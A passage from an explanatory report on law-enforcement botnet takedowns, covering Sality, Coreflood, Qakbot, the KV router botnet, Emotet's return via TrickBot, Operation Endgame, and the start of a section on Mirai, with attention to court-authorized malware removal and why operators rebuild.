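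American prosecutors had charged Bogachev with conspiracy, computer hacking, fraud and money laundering. They later offered $3 million for information leading to his capture, but he was still free in July 2015.

### Sality

Sality outlasted GameOver Zeus by twelve years. It began in 2003 as a virus that infected program files, and it gained a peer-to-peer network in early 2008. It spread when people shared infected files or used infected USB drives, so it could reach new machines without its operator's help.

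This way of spreading also made Sality almost impossible to upgrade. CrowdStrike explains that a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same program files, which would have split the botnet. The sizes of the operator's two incompatible networks, known as versions 3 and 4, support this. Version 4 fixed a serious flaw in how version 3 downloaded files, yet in November 2012 Rossow and colleagues saw only about a tenth as many addresses on version 4 as on version 3. Any weakness in how the bots managed their peer lists was therefore likely to last as long as the botnet.

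CrowdStrike used such weaknesses on August 31, 2026. It first targeted the "super peers," the publicly reachable bots that connected the rest. During the checks that bots made every 40 minutes, it made genuine super peers appear invalid and replaced them with its own sinkholes. Defenders could not contact bots behind firewalls directly, but when one of these bots contacted a sinkhole during its normal checks, the sinkhole cleared the bot's peer list and left it isolated. Rossow and colleagues had been unable to do this in 2012. CrowdStrike describes the technique only as "protocol-level manipulation," so it is unclear exactly what changed.

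Tillmann Werner worked on the 2012 tests, the GameOver Zeus takedown and this operation. He called this operation the most complex botnet takeover CrowdStrike had ever carried out (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

Sality's orders were often web addresses from which bots should download other malware, and a bot that already had such an order could still follow it after losing its peers. During the attack on the peer lists, American authorities seized domain names linked to Sality, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others.

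If Europol's peak of up to one million machines and CrowdStrike's final count of about 15,000 are both roughly right, Sality had lost more than 98 percent of its machines before the takedown began. Much of that decline probably came from people replacing old computers and running antivirus software, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

For the last eight years Sality had mainly distributed EggJagger, a program that watches a computer's clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses. When a victim copies an address to make a payment, EggJagger replaces it with one of the operator's. CrowdStrike estimated that this had brought in at least $150,000. The operator left some of the cryptocurrency unspent, and at its highest price, in January 2025, it was worth about $1.35 million.

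EggJagger can swap an address without new commands, so some victims whose machines are still infected may be sending money to the operator. Malware already on the machines could also let the operator regain access. Rossow and colleagues warned of this in 2013 and advised defenders to check what a loader had installed before sinkholing it.

The authorities announced no arrests and did not name the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in Russia's Bashkortostan region. Two days after the operation, Martin wrote that it was unclear whether the operator would try to rebuild. No one had reported a return in the first few days, but that is too short a time to tell much, since GameOver Zeus's successor took almost six weeks to appear.

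### How much protection decentralization gave

GameOver Zeus ran for almost three years with only minor interruptions, and Sality survived for 18 years after it adopted a peer-to-peer network. ZeroAccess was also among the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets of its day, even though it was relatively easy to sinkhole, and Rossow and colleagues concluded that resilience alone could not explain how long these botnets lasted. Kapko largely credits Sality's survival to its design, but defenders also have to decide that a botnet is worth pursuing. Sality earned its operator perhaps $20,000 a year from its main business, so it was not an obvious priority, though Europol had nonetheless supported work against it since 2017.

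The peer-to-peer design made takedowns more work. Against a botnet with a central server, defenders can often reuse legal papers and registry contacts, but each peer-to-peer protocol needs its own study, its own attack software and sinkholes that keep running for as long as bots remain. The operators of GameOver Zeus made the task harder by combining three routes, so defenders had to master all three and also coordinate police, courts, registries and internet providers.

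Peer-to-peer botnets still depended on shared infrastructure. The peer list replaced the central server, and defenders could attack it from inside because bots had to accept entries from unknown peers. All the botnets that Rossow and colleagues examined were vulnerable to at least one of their attacks. Some operators now avoid running their own peer-to-peer network. GlassWorm, the malware that hid server addresses in Solana transactions, also looked up settings on the public network that BitTorrent users rely on to share files, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*.

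A better-designed network might not have failed in the same way. One of the experts who helped take down GameOver Zeus thought that building a truly resilient network took "a scientist or a skilled researcher," and that the criminals made mistakes because they had neither the training nor the time to study the research. By 2013 academics had published several stronger designs, but Rossow and colleagues knew of no botnet that used them.

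## Removing malware from infected machines by court order

Six weeks after defenders took control of GameOver Zeus from its operators, more than two-thirds of the infections remained, because a sinkhole leaves the malware on the computer. If criminals recover the domain names, they also regain control of the bots, as Mariposa's operators did.

Police who capture a command channel can sometimes use it to remove the malware. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that most botnets let their operators shut bots down remotely. However, the bots may not accept that command from anyone else. Conficker, for example, required signed code, which prevented police from removing it this way.

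### Coreflood

Coreflood, which stole banking passwords from Windows computers, was an old program that did not check who was sending its commands. The Register (2011) reported that it had infected more than two million machines since 2002 and described the American government's response as a step "never before taken in the US."

In April 2011 federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unknown botnet operators. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the court let the prosecutors seize 29 domain names and send infected PCs a command to stop running the malware. On April 12 the prosecutors also seized five command servers and set up two substitutes.

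The stop command worked only until the infected machine restarted, so the substitute servers had to keep sending it. Stopping Coreflood still helped with removal, because the malware could no longer update itself and antivirus companies had time to learn to recognize its latest versions.

The court order allowed the servers to send the command only to computers in the United States. WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011) notes that the government could keep only each computer's address, its network port and the time of contact. Nobody knew how many computers were infected, because the government had given up the data that would have told them apart.

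In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), prosecutors reported that the daily number of check-in messages from Coreflood bots had fallen in ten days by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent abroad, where the servers sent no stop commands. Much of the decline therefore probably came from antivirus updates, which worked in every country. The stop command still helped victims. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without data leaking out in the meantime.

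The court extended the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*. Prosecutors then began to delete Coreflood, but only from computers whose owners had signed a consent form. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*, an FBI agent later testified that they had removed it from 19,000 of these computers and that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95 percent.

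### One warrant for many districts

Coreflood became a model for other civil cases. The U.S. Department of Justice cited Coreflood and GameOver Zeus as precedents when it asked a court to authorize a substitute server against Dridex, another program that stole banking details.

Criminal search warrants were harder to use because a federal judge could usually issue them only for property in the judge's own district, and a botnet's victims may live in all 94 federal districts. Since a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, one judge has been able to authorize remote searches across the country if the case involves intentional damage to computers and the damaged machines are in five or more districts. The committee that drafted the change had botnets in mind and expected investigators to install software remotely on large numbers of victims' computers, according to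 the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, filed in a 2023 case about infected routers.

The rule allows investigators to "search" computers and to "seize or copy" information, but it doesn't mention deleting anything. In the router case, the FBI argued that deletion is a kind of seizure. It said the government could seize the routers because the hackers had used them to commit crimes, and that deleting the malware remotely was less intrusive than taking the routers away.

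### Taking over Qakbot

Qakbot began in about 2007 as a program for stealing bank details and became a loader whose operators sold access to ransomware gangs. It spread mainly through email. Krebs on Security (2023) cites an estimate that Qakbot accounted for nearly a third of all loader infections in the first half of 2023.

Qakbot's operators recorded fees linked to about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023, according to an FBI agent's warrant application that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) later published. In one case, a company paid about $100,000, of which roughly $48,000 went to the operators.

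The botnet had three tiers of servers. The first-tier servers were infected computers with an extra module that relayed traffic. DefendEdge's *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure* reports 853 of them in 63 countries in June 2023. The operators rented the second- and third-tier servers outside the United States and sent their orders from the third tier. Each bot had a list of 10 to 20 relays and tried to contact them every one to four minutes.

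The FBI had broken into computers that the operators used to run the botnet and had obtained their encryption keys. A judge in Los Angeles approved the warrant on August 21, 2023, and gave the bureau 14 days to carry out its plan:

1. Identify the relays in use at the time.
2. Use the malware's own commands to make each relay replace its relay module with one written by the FBI. The new module had a different encryption key, which locked the operators out.
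3. Order the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of the operators' second tier.
4. When an infected computer checked in, tell it to download a removal program.

Secureworks researchers saw the botnet start distributing this program late on August 25 (*Law enforcement takes down Qakbot*). The program used Qakbot's shutdown command to end the running process cleanly. This was probably enough to keep Qakbot from starting again after a reboot, because while Qakbot is running, it deletes the setting that makes it start with Windows and restores that setting only just before the computer restarts.

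*QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (2023), from the security blog cyber.wtf, concluded that the file would in practice remove Qakbot from most computers running Windows 10 or 11, but could leave it on some older ones. Machines that had been switched off for a long time might have relay lists too old to reach the FBI. The blog considered these leftover copies fairly harmless, since they would find either no working server or one that police controlled.

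The program did not remove other malware that criminals had already installed through Qakbot, such as ransomware or password stealers. This was a serious gap because criminals used Qakbot mainly to install other malware. A ransomware gang could still be on a company's network after the program removed Qakbot that weekend.

In *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency and reported more than 700,000 infected computers, including more than 200,000 in the United States. Police and prosecutors in six European countries took part in the takedown, and the partners seized more than 50 servers.

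The FBI identified the 700,000 infections by internet address between September 2022 and mid-June 2023, but some reports treated the figure as the number of computers freed. Some of the infected computers must have been clean or out of use by August, and counting by address has the problems that the Torpig researchers found. Krebs on Security put the number of computers cleaned in the tens of thousands.

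### Qakbot's return

The operation did not reach the system that Qakbot's operators used to send malicious email. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that people linked to Qakbot began a campaign to spread the Ransom Knight ransomware in early August and continued it after the takedown.

Qakbot itself reappeared on December 11, less than four months after the operation. According to SC Media, Microsoft's researchers saw hospitality companies receive a small number of emails that appeared to come from the U.S. Internal Revenue Service. The attached PDF linked to a new version of the malware. This recovery was much weaker than Torpig's or Glupteba's because the operators had to infect new computers one at a time. Other loaders had meanwhile taken over much of Qakbot's business.

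In May 2025 American prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow, with leading the group behind Qakbot. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) alleges that he and his associates also broke into companies without a botnet. They would sign an employee up for so many mailing lists that the inbox became unusable, then call or write to them posing as technical support and ask for access to the computer. The group then sold or gave this access to ransomware gangs, as it had done with Qakbot infections.

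According to the indictment, Gallyamov received about 29 bitcoin, then worth around $3 million, from two ransomware victims in January 2025. The group had lost its infected computers in the takedown, but if the allegations are true, it still had the skills and customers it needed to keep making money.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* announced a claim to more than $24 million in cryptocurrency seized from Gallyamov. Most of the increase over the $8.6 million seized in 2023 came from the rising price of bitcoin, because the FBI had taken more than 170 bitcoin in the first operation and only about 30 more in April 2025. Gallyamov was not in custody when the charges became public, according to SecurityBrief US.

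### KV and the routers

The router case concerned the KV botnet. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese government, used it to hide the source of its break-ins to American power, water, transport and communications networks. The group sent its traffic through hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States, most of them Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates.

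The KV malware existed only in a router's working memory, so restarting the router removed it. But few people restart a router that seems to work, and the hackers could reinfect a restarted one through the same security hole.

On December 6, 2023, a judge in Texas authorized the FBI to send the botnet's own commands to these routers. One command made infected routers identify themselves, and another deleted the malware. The FBI also changed the routers' settings to block contact with the rest of the botnet and make reinfection harder.

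These protective changes were also temporary. The FBI had promised the court that owners could reverse them, which they could do by restarting the router. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, which made the operation public on January 31, 2024, warned that a restart without similar precautions would leave the router open to reinfection. The lasting solution was to replace the router, which the FBI could only recommend.

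The hackers tried to rebuild within days. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the internet carrier Lumen, watched them work for eight hours on December 8, almost ten hours the next day and one hour on December 11. Its report *KV-botnet* counts 3,045 devices that the hackers contacted, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. In a normal month they had infected about 100. About 630 of the contacted devices connected to the hackers' download server on more than one day in December, which Black Lotus Labs interpreted as a reinfection rate of about 21 percent.

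Lumen prevented a fuller recovery by discarding all traffic on its network to the hackers' servers, first in mid-December and again in January when it found their backup servers. Black Lotus Labs saw no new command servers that month and judged the main part of the botnet "inert." Deleting the malware would probably not have been enough without also blocking this traffic, since the hackers knew which devices to attack again.

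Later reports that the botnet had come back are less convincing than they sound. Security Affairs' *China's Volt Typhoon botnet has re-emerged* relays a claim by the company SecurityScorecard that the hackers compromised 30 percent of the visible routers of two Cisco models in 37 days. According to Cyber Daily, SecurityScorecard observed the connections from December 1, 2023, to January 7, 2024. That period is also 37 days long and includes the takedown, so the figure is little evidence of a later revival.

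JDY, a related network that the same hackers used to scan the internet for targets, did recover. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024, apparently because its operators were busy trying to save KV, but by June 2026 it had more than 1,500 again. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* adds that it had spread from two Cisco models to devices from at least seven manufacturers. The 2023 warrant covered only routers with the KV malware. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, sees a cycle in which the United States finds and disrupts these networks and China rebuilds them.

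Operators can also attack a clean-up in progress. During a similar operation against another Chinese botnet in September 2024, someone flooded the FBI's servers with traffic but failed to stop the removal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

### Gootloader

The Gootloader operation of November 2026 is the latest use of this power. Most of the cleaned machines were part of the system that spread the malware by offering fake legal documents to visitors to hacked websites. Europol counted 681 cleaned websites, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). The U.S. Department of Justice gives a figure of more than 100 servers. The two figures are compatible because one server can host many sites and Europol's count covers a wider operation by nine countries.

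Cleaning a website protects its future visitors, but it doesn't help people who have already downloaded the malware. It also doesn't fix the weakness that let the criminals in, so the authorities advised WordPress users to change their passwords and install security updates. Three weeks later, it is too early to know how many sites will stay clean.

### Machines abroad

An American warrant of this kind covers only computers in the United States, while most botnets are spread across many countries. In the Coreflood case, the FBI sent foreign police the addresses of infected computers and left any further action to them. The KV operation was also limited to routers in the United States.

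The FBI went further with Qakbot by replacing software on computers abroad, although its warrant covered only American ones. The agent had told the judge that victims "throughout the world" would download the removal program. About 500,000 of the 700,000 infections were outside the United States, as were many of the relays whose software the FBI replaced. Police from only six other countries, all European, took part in the operation, but the relays alone were in 63 countries.

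Police can avoid part of this problem by letting each country act on its own territory. During the 2021 removal of Emotet, police outside the United States replaced a file on a server in their own country, and infected computers everywhere downloaded the replacement. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, Newman then asked for an American warrant for the computers in the United States. This gave clear authority over the server and the American computers, but not over infected computers in countries that had never been asked.

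Since 2019, Dutch police have been able, with a judge's approval, to break into a suspect's computer and make data on it inaccessible, which comes close to a power to disable malware. The German and French codes of criminal procedure also allow remote access, but mainly to gather evidence, so they are a less obvious basis for deleting software from a victim's machine.

### Consent, damage and precedent

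The FBI asked owners before it deleted Coreflood from their machines, but it deleted Qakbot and KV without telling owners until afterwards. It got permission to delay notice by 30 days for Qakbot and asked for up to 60 days for KV. It argued that warning hundreds of thousands of owners would also alert the operators, who could then destroy evidence or change the malware. This argument is persuasive for the first few days, but much less so once the operators have noticed the operation, as KV's did almost immediately.

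Prosecutors also argue that consent isn't legally necessary. They cite *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1978 that police with a warrant may search the property of someone who is not a suspect. But that case was about searching for evidence, and changing the software on an innocent person's computer is a greater intrusion. The FBI accepted that deletion interferes with the owner's property and said it sought a warrant for that reason.

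In the Qakbot operation, infected computers contacted the FBI's server through the malware, and a clean computer had neither the relay list nor the keys to do so. These details don't support the objection in Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) that the warrant seemed to let the FBI break into every computer it could reach and find out afterward which were infected. The article's objection to FBI software on private computers was stronger, since the owners had no chance to refuse it.

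A removal program could also break something on the infected computer, which is why the Torpig researchers refused to send even a blank file to the bots. The FBI told the judges that it had tested its Qakbot software extensively and had tried the KV commands on every Cisco and NetGear model it had found in the botnet. It also promised not to collect the contents of anyone's files. These assurances came from the agency seeking the warrant, and a laboratory test can't cover every combination of software on 200,000 computers.

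Judges have mostly granted the requests despite such objections, usually without hearing from anyone on the other side, because botnet operators don't come to court and victims don't know there is a case. In the Coreflood case, prosecutors cited the operators' absence as a reason to decide from written filings alone. Each approval makes the next request look more routine. In 2011 the government asked to pause a program on American computers and sought written consent before deleting it. By 2023 it could replace the software on infected machines and tell the owners a month later.

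## Arrests, and rebuilding by operators who stay free

Qakbot's operators were still free after the August 2023 takedown and were sending out a new version within four months. Emotet, a larger loader, had recovered similarly. Police from eight countries took it over in January 2021, and its operators rebuilt it ten months later with the help of another botnet, TrickBot.

### How Emotet worked

Emotet began in 2014 as a program that stole bank details and later became a loader, whose operators charged other criminals, including those behind TrickBot and the Ryuk ransomware, for access to infected computers. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that one infected computer could send a dozen or more malicious emails a minute. Many were fake replies to real conversations that Emotet had copied from victims' inboxes, so they seemed to come from someone the recipient knew.

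In 2017 Emotet infected the computers of a school district in North Carolina, disabling its network for about two weeks and costing it more than $1.4 million. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the worldwide damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukrainian authorities put the damage to American and European banks alone at $2.5 billion, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian cyberpolice dismantles international hacking scheme*.

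By September 2019 the operators were running three separate botnets, which the research team Cryptolaemus named epochs 1, 2 and 3. *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, by the FBI agent Newman (2021), describes three tiers of servers behind them. The first tier consisted mostly of web servers hacked without their owners' knowledge. Each bot had a list of dozens of these servers and tried them in turn about every 15 minutes. The hacked servers passed the bot's messages to rented servers in the second tier, which passed them on to the third, where the operators had their control panels. Cleaning one hacked web server therefore achieved little, because the bots moved on to the next.

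Emotet sometimes went quiet without police action. It sent no malicious email from early February to mid-July 2020, then quickly overtook its rivals in email volume. Several months of inactivity were therefore poor evidence that it had shut down permanently.

### The seizure of January 2021

On January 27, 2021, the authorities announced that they had taken control of Emotet's infrastructure, which Eurojust put at several hundred servers. Police had gained access to some of the second- and third-tier servers and replaced an Emotet update with their own file. Bots that downloaded the file received new encryption keys and a new list of servers, all belonging to the police. These servers sent the bots no commands and recorded only where each bot was connecting from, so that the authorities could notify its owner.

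German police had also prepared a routine that deleted Emotet on April 25, 2021, from computers that had received their software. It didn't remove any other malware that criminals had installed through Emotet, such as TrickBot or a password stealer.

It is unclear how many computers the police reached. They identified about 1.6 million infected internet addresses worldwide, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. By February 19 only about 2,000 American computers had received the file, and Newman told the court that thousands had not. A computer received the file only if it was switched on and contacted the right server. The police probably reached a larger share of infected computers than a comparison of these counts would indicate, since counts of addresses overstate the number of machines.

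The operation achieved less against the people behind Emotet. Ukrainian police searched properties in and around Kharkiv and seized computers, bank cards and money. They said they had identified two Ukrainians but, according to the Kyiv Post, would not say whether they had arrested anyone. SearchSecurity reported that the two had kept the infrastructure running and faced up to 12 years in prison. Police had also identified other members of the group but were still trying to detain them.

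### The return in November 2021

A few leftover Emotet emails circulated in the weeks after the takedown, but Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, saw nothing new after that until November. On Sunday, November 14, at 9:26 p.m. UTC, computers that cyber.wtf (2021) used to monitor TrickBot received a command to download an unfamiliar file. The file was a new version of Emotet, compiled 36 minutes earlier. Cisco Talos saw several TrickBot servers send the same command to machines from different TrickBot campaigns, so this was probably more than one customer's experiment.

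The new bots were sending large amounts of malicious email by the next day. Many messages were replies to conversations from as far back as October 2020, which suggests the operators still had email they had stolen before the takedown.

Intel 471's *How the new Emotet differs from previous versions* (2021) found that much of the program was the same as before. The loader appeared to be based on code from December 2020 or January 2021, so the operators had kept a recent copy of the source code. They had made several changes:

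- They replaced the old encryption keys and switched to a different type of encryption.
- They divided the new bots between two new botnets, epochs 4 and 5.
- Each bot now had to send a list of the programs running on its computer before it received any other modules. The operators could have used this list to avoid researchers' test machines.
- They expanded the commands for running other files, which made Emotet more useful to customers who wanted to install their own malware.

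By December 7 Emotet was installing Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that ransomware gangs also use to control the networks they break into. Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 bots in 179 countries by early March 2022. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* reports a significant number of infections in the first quarter of that year, many of them in Japan. Emotet was again a serious threat, though probably much smaller than before. The earlier figure of 1.6 million covered a longer period and counted addresses, so it is not directly comparable with the 130,000.

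The second Emotet lasted about a year and a half, with long breaks. It went quiet in July 2022, returned for a few weeks that November and came back again in March 2023. Its last known campaigns ended that spring, and as of December 2026 it appears to be inactive. No police operation accounts for this. One likely reason is that in 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros (small programs inside documents) in Office files from the internet. Emotet had relied on persuading people to run them. The Conti ransomware group, an important customer, also broke up that year.

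### What operators need to rebuild

Emotet's return gives a fairly clear picture of what the January operation had taken and what it had missed.

| What the operators needed | What happened to it in January 2021 |
|---|---|
| Source code | They kept a recent copy. |
| Control of the old bots | They lost it on every computer that received the police file. |
| Signing and encryption keys | The old keys stopped working on those computers, but the operators could create new ones. |
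| Stolen email to imitate | They kept at least some of it. |
| Money | Police seized some in Ukraine, but the amount is unknown. |
| Customers | At least one major customer still wanted the service. |
| Machines for the first new copies | TrickBot was still running and could provide them. |

Keys matter most to an operator who wants to recover existing bots. Emotet's operators created new keys for their new botnets, which suggests that they had given up on their old bots. Police had cut the operators off from those machines, but this couldn't prevent them from infecting others.

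Money was probably not much of an obstacle either. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) quotes figures from Britain's National Crime Agency, which found that the group moved $10.5 million through one cryptocurrency platform over two years and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure in the same period. The $10.5 million isn't all profit, but it would have covered the infrastructure costs about 20 times over.

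Demand from customers may have been the main reason Emotet returned. Trend Micro reports that AdvIntel, another security company, believes Conti's operators strongly influenced the decision to bring the loader back because they had relied on it to get into victims' networks.

TrickBot saved Emotet's operators time. Overnight, it gave them infected machines that could start sending email immediately. Without another botnet, they would have had to infect their first computers by email, as Qakbot's operators did two years later with a small campaign. The head start was clearly valuable, although these are only two cases and the groups differed in other ways.

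### Why TrickBot was still available

TrickBot had survived two attacks in autumn 2020. US Cyber Command, which conducts the American military's operations on computer networks, carried out the first in late September. It sent TrickBot's bots a false settings file that gave their server's address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. A bot that accepted the file could no longer reach the operators. Cyber Command also filled TrickBot's records with invented victims. American officials worried that criminals might use the botnet to spread ransomware during the November election.

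In October, a federal court in Virginia gave Microsoft permission to have TrickBot's servers disabled. Microsoft had argued, among other things, that the malware infringed its copyright in Windows code. By October 18, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, including nearly all of those the operators had added in response.

TechTarget writes that Microsoft "nearly eliminated" TrickBot, but that its operators quickly restored the infrastructure. The false settings file had not reached every bot, and the operators could rent more servers. They also still had Emotet, which had been installing TrickBot on victims' computers for years. When police took over Emotet three months later, an expert in ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* predicted that its operators would rebuild as TrickBot's had.

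TrickBot and Emotet could each help the other recover. Cyber Command and Microsoft attacked TrickBot while Emotet was still running, and police attacked Emotet after TrickBot had recovered. Taking down both at once would have made rebuilding harder, at least until the operators found another partner.

### Operation Endgame

In May 2024, police in Europe and North America began Operation Endgame, a campaign that attacked many loaders at the same time. They presented it as the start of a continuing effort (Krebs on Security, 2024) and have since announced four more major waves.

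| Wave | Main targets | Servers | Domain names | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, TrickBot | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, TrickBot, WarmCookie | More than 300 | 650 | 37 identified, 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |
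| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | No arrests in Eurojust's announcement |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | No arrests announced |

The first wave grew out of the Emotet investigation. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) says that some of the people arrested had helped to run Emotet. It also says that Emotet's operators created the botnets targeted in this wave, but they can't all have been created as successors to Emotet, since Emotet was already distributing IcedID and TrickBot before its own takedown. The Record's *Over 100 malware servers shut down in 'largest ever' operation against botnets* (2024) links the targets to at least 15 ransomware groups, which shows why police concentrated on loaders.

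Police also tried to seize the proceeds. One suspect had earned at least €69 million by renting infrastructure to ransomware gangs. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024) reports that the authorities obtained an order to seize that amount and blocked 99 cryptocurrency wallets that held more than €70 million. Collecting the money was slower, and a year later Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) put total cryptocurrency seizures at €21.2 million. In the June 2026 wave, the authorities and their partners flagged another €41 million to make it harder to spend, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026).

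Police also named suspects publicly, adding eight fugitives to Europe's Most Wanted list in the first wave, according to DW's *Europol hits malware network in major cybercrime operation*. In 2025 German authorities planned to add 18 more. Being named can make travel riskier for suspects, and potential partners learn that police have identified them.

The campaign's publicity is also meant to undermine trust among criminals. Someone who rents malware has to trust that its operator is competent and hasn't let police see the customer records. In November 2025 police contacted users of criminal services directly and invited them to share information over Telegram, according to the Europol announcement reproduced in Dissent's *End of the game for cybercrime infrastructure* (2025). They also published an AI-generated film mocking the criminals behind Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords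 and other data (heise online, *Operation Endgame 3*, 2025). Europol's announcement mentioned that the main suspect had access to more than 100,000 victims' cryptocurrency wallets. Rhadamanthys customers might well have wondered whether he was taking the most valuable wallets for himself.

This pressure appears to work in the short term. TechNadu's *Not the End Yet* (2025) cites a message telling Rhadamanthys operators to stop work immediately because of the European police. It is much harder to tell whether criminals stay frightened or move to a service with a better reputation.

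The two waves of 2026 also did more for victims. Police and their partners cleaned nearly 15,000 hacked websites that had been spreading SocGholish through fake browser updates, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* (2026). Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports the recovery of 27 million sets of stolen data. Dutch police's *Operation Endgame* gives a lower total to date, 24 million login details from at least 384,000 computers. Returning this information lets victims change their passwords, but it doesn't stop criminals from using copies already sold.

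### Has Endgame had a lasting effect?

The number of servers seized measures police work rather than crime prevented. None of the announcements compares infections before a wave with infections several months later, so the best evidence is which malware returned.

Several of Operation Endgame's targets reappeared. Bumblebee was on the list in both 2024 and 2025. DanaBot had resurfaced by November 2025, six months after police attacked it, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. TrickBot also appears twice, but its operators had largely abandoned the botnet in early 2022, so the second action may have targeted the people more than the software. IcedID and Pikabot are missing from the later lists, which is consistent with a lasting effect, though police could also have had other priorities.

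StealC, another password-stealing program, is the clearest example of how the method has changed. After the June 2026 takedown, Dutch police kept watching for new StealC servers. *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Dutch police, 2026) reports that they and their partners had removed 102 by November. *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026) presents these removals as part of one week's action, but the Dutch account suggests they took place over about five months. The criminals were evidently still trying to rebuild, so police treated the takedown as continuing work, which is probably more realistic than expecting one operation to be enough.

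### Do only arrests last?

Emotet's recovery partly supports the view that police have to arrest a botnet's operators because everything else can be replaced. Its operators lost hundreds of servers and a very large number of bots, yet returned after only ten months.

Some botnets have stayed down while their operators remained free. The original GameOver Zeus network never recovered, although its operator, Bogachev, avoided arrest in Russia. Nobody identified Conficker's author, who never regained control of the computers running the worm's older versions. Emotet faded in 2023 without any announced arrest of its leaders. An operator can lose interest or customers, or decide that rebuilding isn't worth the trouble.

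Arrests can also fail to stop a botnet, particularly when the group can replace the people arrested. American authorities arrested Alla Witte, a Latvian programmer who had worked on TrickBot, in Miami in February 2021. South Korea extradited another TrickBot developer, Vladimir Dunaev, to the United States that October. Less than a month later, TrickBot's servers were installing the new Emotet. Arrests are even less effective once the source code is public, as the Mirai case had already shown.

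Police often cannot reach the people they most want to arrest. In June 2024 police in Kyiv identified a 28-year-old man who had disguised Conti ransomware as harmless files for a Russian group, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Cyber police in Kyiv expose accomplice of Russian hackers* (2024). The group had used his work in an attack on a company in the Netherlands and Belgium in late 2021. Losing a specialist like this can inconvenience a group, but it can hire another. In the VenomRAT case, by contrast, police in Greece arrested the main suspect a week before they took down the servers. An arrest like that should have the most effect, but the case is too recent and too isolated to prove much.

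Russia's constitution forbids extraditing citizens, and Russian authorities have seldom prosecuted people for attacks on foreign victims. Foreign police therefore usually have to wait for a suspect to travel. Leaders who stay in Russia are rarely caught, so the record of arrests contains few examples of what happens when police remove the person who controls the code, the money and the customers.

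For those leaders, Endgame's other methods are the only options available. In November 2026 Dutch police said they had taken investigative steps against Gootloader's main suspect, but Reyes (2026), in *Operation Endgame hits Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC*, noted that no arrests had been announced. Seizing money and publishing names can make the business less profitable and harder to run, but the operator remains free to try again. Prosecutors say that Qakbot's alleged leader was still organizing attacks on American victims in January 2025, well over a year after the FBI took over his botnet.

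## Reinfection of unpatched devices and reuse of leaked code

American prosecutors convicted the creators of Mirai, malware that infects home routers, cameras and similar devices, less than a year and a half after it appeared. Botnets built from its code are still attacking websites ten years later. By the time police caught the creators, anyone could download the code, and infected devices were usually as easy to break into after a clean-up as before.

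### How Mirai spread

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked the malware for seven months, mainly by recording all traffic sent to a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Mirai's probes were easy to recognize because a number in each probe that is normally random always matched the address being probed.

Each bot sent connection requests to random addresses, looking for devices that offered Telnet, an old system for logging in remotely. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings that owners had never changed, such as "admin" or "12345". If a device accepted only one pair on the list, a bot had about a one-in-six chance of getting in on each visit.

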